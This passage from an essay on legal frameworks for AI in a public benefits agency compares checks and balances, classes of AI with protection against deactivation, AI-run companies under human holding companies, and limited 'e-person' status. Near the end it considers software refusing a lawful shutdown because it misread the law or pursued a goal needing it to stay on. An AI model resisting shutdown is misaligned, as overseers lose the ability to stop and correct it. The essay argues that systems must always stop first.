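Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues borrow their remedy from James Madison, one of the designers of the American constitution, who wanted to divide power so that nobody could hold all of it. Some of their checks are local or temporary:

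- Communities could veto an AI system after an assessment of its effects.
- People could override it in high-stakes decisions.
- Its authority to decide would expire unless the legislature renewed it.

Other measures are central. An independent body could demand documents and punish violations, organisations that use AI would owe a duty of loyalty to the people it affects, and the state would own some AI infrastructure instead of renting all of it.

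The expiry date is the most useful of these for the benefits agency. Once staff and procedures have adapted to a system, it stays in place unless someone makes the effort to remove it. If its authority lapses every three years, ministers have to defend its record to keep it. But the expiry date works only if the agency could manage without the system. Otherwise the legislature will renew the authority every time, just as the Pentagon had to keep using a supplier it said it distrusted.

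The comparison with Madison is weaker than it looks. In his scheme, each branch of government has its own interests and resists the others when they overreach. The agency's software has no legitimate interest to defend against the ministry that runs it. It adds to the ministry's power, so what looks like a fourth branch may be one of the other three made much stronger. People's main check, refusing to deal with an AI, is also missing here. A man who needs his disability benefit cannot refuse to deal with the agency the way a shopper can refuse to deal with a chatbot.

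The scheme therefore helps most with lock-in and the concentration of power. It does not settle who is accountable for an error, as Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues acknowledge. They also warn that such arrangements can end up with more and more committees while decisions stall.

### Different rules for different machines

The rules could also vary with the kind of AI. In *Beyond Tools and Persons*, Ning and Ding (2026) sort AI systems into three classes by scoring how deeply each is involved in computing, the physical world, social life and thinking.

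| Class | Example | What the law would do |
|---|---|---|
| Confined actor | A factory robot, a diagnostic program | Apply strict product liability and safety certification |
| Socially aware interactor | A companion robot, an AI tutor | Add duties of care, and protect it against arbitrary deactivation |
| Fully integrated agent | A future system that runs a city | Give it a limited, purpose-built legal personality |

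A system can change class even if its code stays the same. A robot that an elderly woman bought to clean her flat may become her main companion. Ning and Ding would therefore reassess a system after a major update, after about a year of use, or when users report that their relationship with it has changed.

Dividing AI systems into classes avoids the mistake of writing one rule for everything people call AI. But the classes follow social involvement more closely than power. A program that decides a million claims with almost no social interaction would probably count as a confined actor, like a factory robot. If the agency added a friendly assistant that remembered each claimant and asked about their health, that might move the system up a class and protect it against deactivation.

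Ning and Ding have a good reason for that protection, because people form attachments to such machines and withdrawing one can distress them. But it is the user who suffers, so the law could give the right to the user. The elderly woman could be entitled to three months' notice and help finding a replacement, and the maker could still stop a dangerous robot immediately.

### Personhood with a person behind it

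Brensing uses two companies to try to get the benefits of an AI-run company without losing control of it. An AI system runs the operating company day to day, and that company can own assets and sign contracts. A holding company owns and directs the operating company, can veto its decisions or shut it down, and bears the final liability. A human with a legal duty of care controls the holding company. A pilot using a Cypriot company is under development.

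Certain events would suspend the AI's authority immediately, including a crime, a serious security breach or an unexplained departure from the company's stated purpose. The holding company would then take over. A benefits agency that hired such a firm could add its own trigger, such as an audit that finds more than 3% of decisions wrong.

This repairs the worst weakness of a company with nobody in it, since an identifiable person can always correct the company. It also gives the claimant a clear defendant, but it does not guarantee that the defendant can pay. If the operating company has £5 million and the holding company has £1 million, victims can collect £6 million of their £20 million. Brensing replies that European courts can look behind a company that someone uses to evade obligations. That helps against abuse, but it would not clearly cover an honest firm that made 20,000 ordinary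 mistakes and had too little money to pay for them.

The plan requires the operating company to spend half its profits on research, legal initiatives and political advocacy, including advocacy for the possible recognition of artificial entities. That would be hard to defend in a public contract, because if the benefits agency were the company's customer, taxpayers would be helping to fund a campaign for AI personhood. Anyone who fears that one right for AI leads to the next has good reason to object to this requirement, and the rest of the structure works without it.

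Baeyaert (2025), in *Beyond Personhood*, is more cautious and would recognise AI systems only in particular settings, with final responsibility staying with humans. One version of this is a narrow "e-person", which could hold money, make contracts and pay for harm by default when nobody can trace it to a particular human's fault, but would have no constitutional rights.

That would spare the man with the bad back having to prove which programmer or official was at fault. This would be useful in Europe, where the Commission in 2025 withdrew a draft directive that would have eased the burden of proof for some people harmed by AI. In the benefits agency, the e-person would pay the first £5 million, and the people and institutions behind it would owe the other £15 million. The arrangement is sound, but compulsory insurance, with a ministry paying the rest, would achieve the same result.

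Baeyaert shares the fear that companies would hide behind such an entity, and also worries that an entity created so that victims could sue it might later claim patents, data or a right to due process, much as companies acquired political rights that nobody had planned. To prevent this, Baeyaert proposes a statute that lists exactly what the entity can do. A later legislature could lengthen the list, but it would have to do so openly.

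### Which combinations hold together

Most of these proposals can be combined, because they repair different things. Others conflict unless the law says which rule comes first.

| Combination | Compatible? | What the law has to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Software grants clear claims, officials decide the rest | Yes | Which decisions it reserves for officials |
| An AI-run company gives advice, officials decide | Yes | That the company has no access to payments |
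| Law-following software, a ministry that pays for errors | Yes | That victims can sue the ministry |
| A person is liable for an AI but cannot veto it | No | Give that person a veto, or make someone else liable |
| The AI's authority expires before its contract does | No | End both on the same day |
| A duty to stop on command, a right not to be stopped | No | That the system stops first and any hearing comes later |

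The first combination suits the benefits agency best. If software can safely grant 700,000 straightforward claims, the same £5 million pays for officials to spend 33 minutes instead of ten on each of the remaining 300,000, which is long enough to telephone the claimant. When the software wrongly grants a claim, the agency should bear the loss unless the claimant lied.

Making a person liable for decisions she cannot veto is unfair, and it fails in practice because she cannot protect herself by being careful. She can only insure herself, hide her money or refuse the job, and the people who accept it anyway may be those with nothing to lose.

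A long contract can undermine an expiry date on an AI-run company's authority. Suppose the legislature lets the company decide claims for three years, but the agency signs a ten-year contract with it. When the authority lapses, the company can sue for seven years of lost fees, and ministers will consider that cost when deciding whether to renew. An expiry date therefore protects the public only if every contract made under the authority ends on the same day, without compensation.

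The conflict over shutdown is the most serious. Ning and Ding would forbid only "arbitrary" deactivation, but someone has to judge what is arbitrary. If the agency's software kept running until a court decided, it could make more than 50 errors a day. So the pause has to come before the hearing, as it would for any AI system with rights. Brensing's structure works in a similar way, since the holding company can always shut the AI down, and public reports discourage it from doing so without a good reason.

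Law-following AI creates a subtler form of the same problem. Suppose that, a week before an election, a minister orders the agency's software to stop so that payments are delayed in a region that votes against her. The order is probably unlawful, and the software has a duty to refuse unlawful orders. But to do that, it has to judge which shutdowns are lawful. If it misread the law, or had a goal it could reach only by staying on, it might refuse a lawful shutdown.

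It is safer to let an AI agent refuse to act, as long as it always stops when told to. Under this rule, the people in that region can't rely on the software to protect them, so they need a court that can order the payments to resume within days and enough officials to make the payments by hand.
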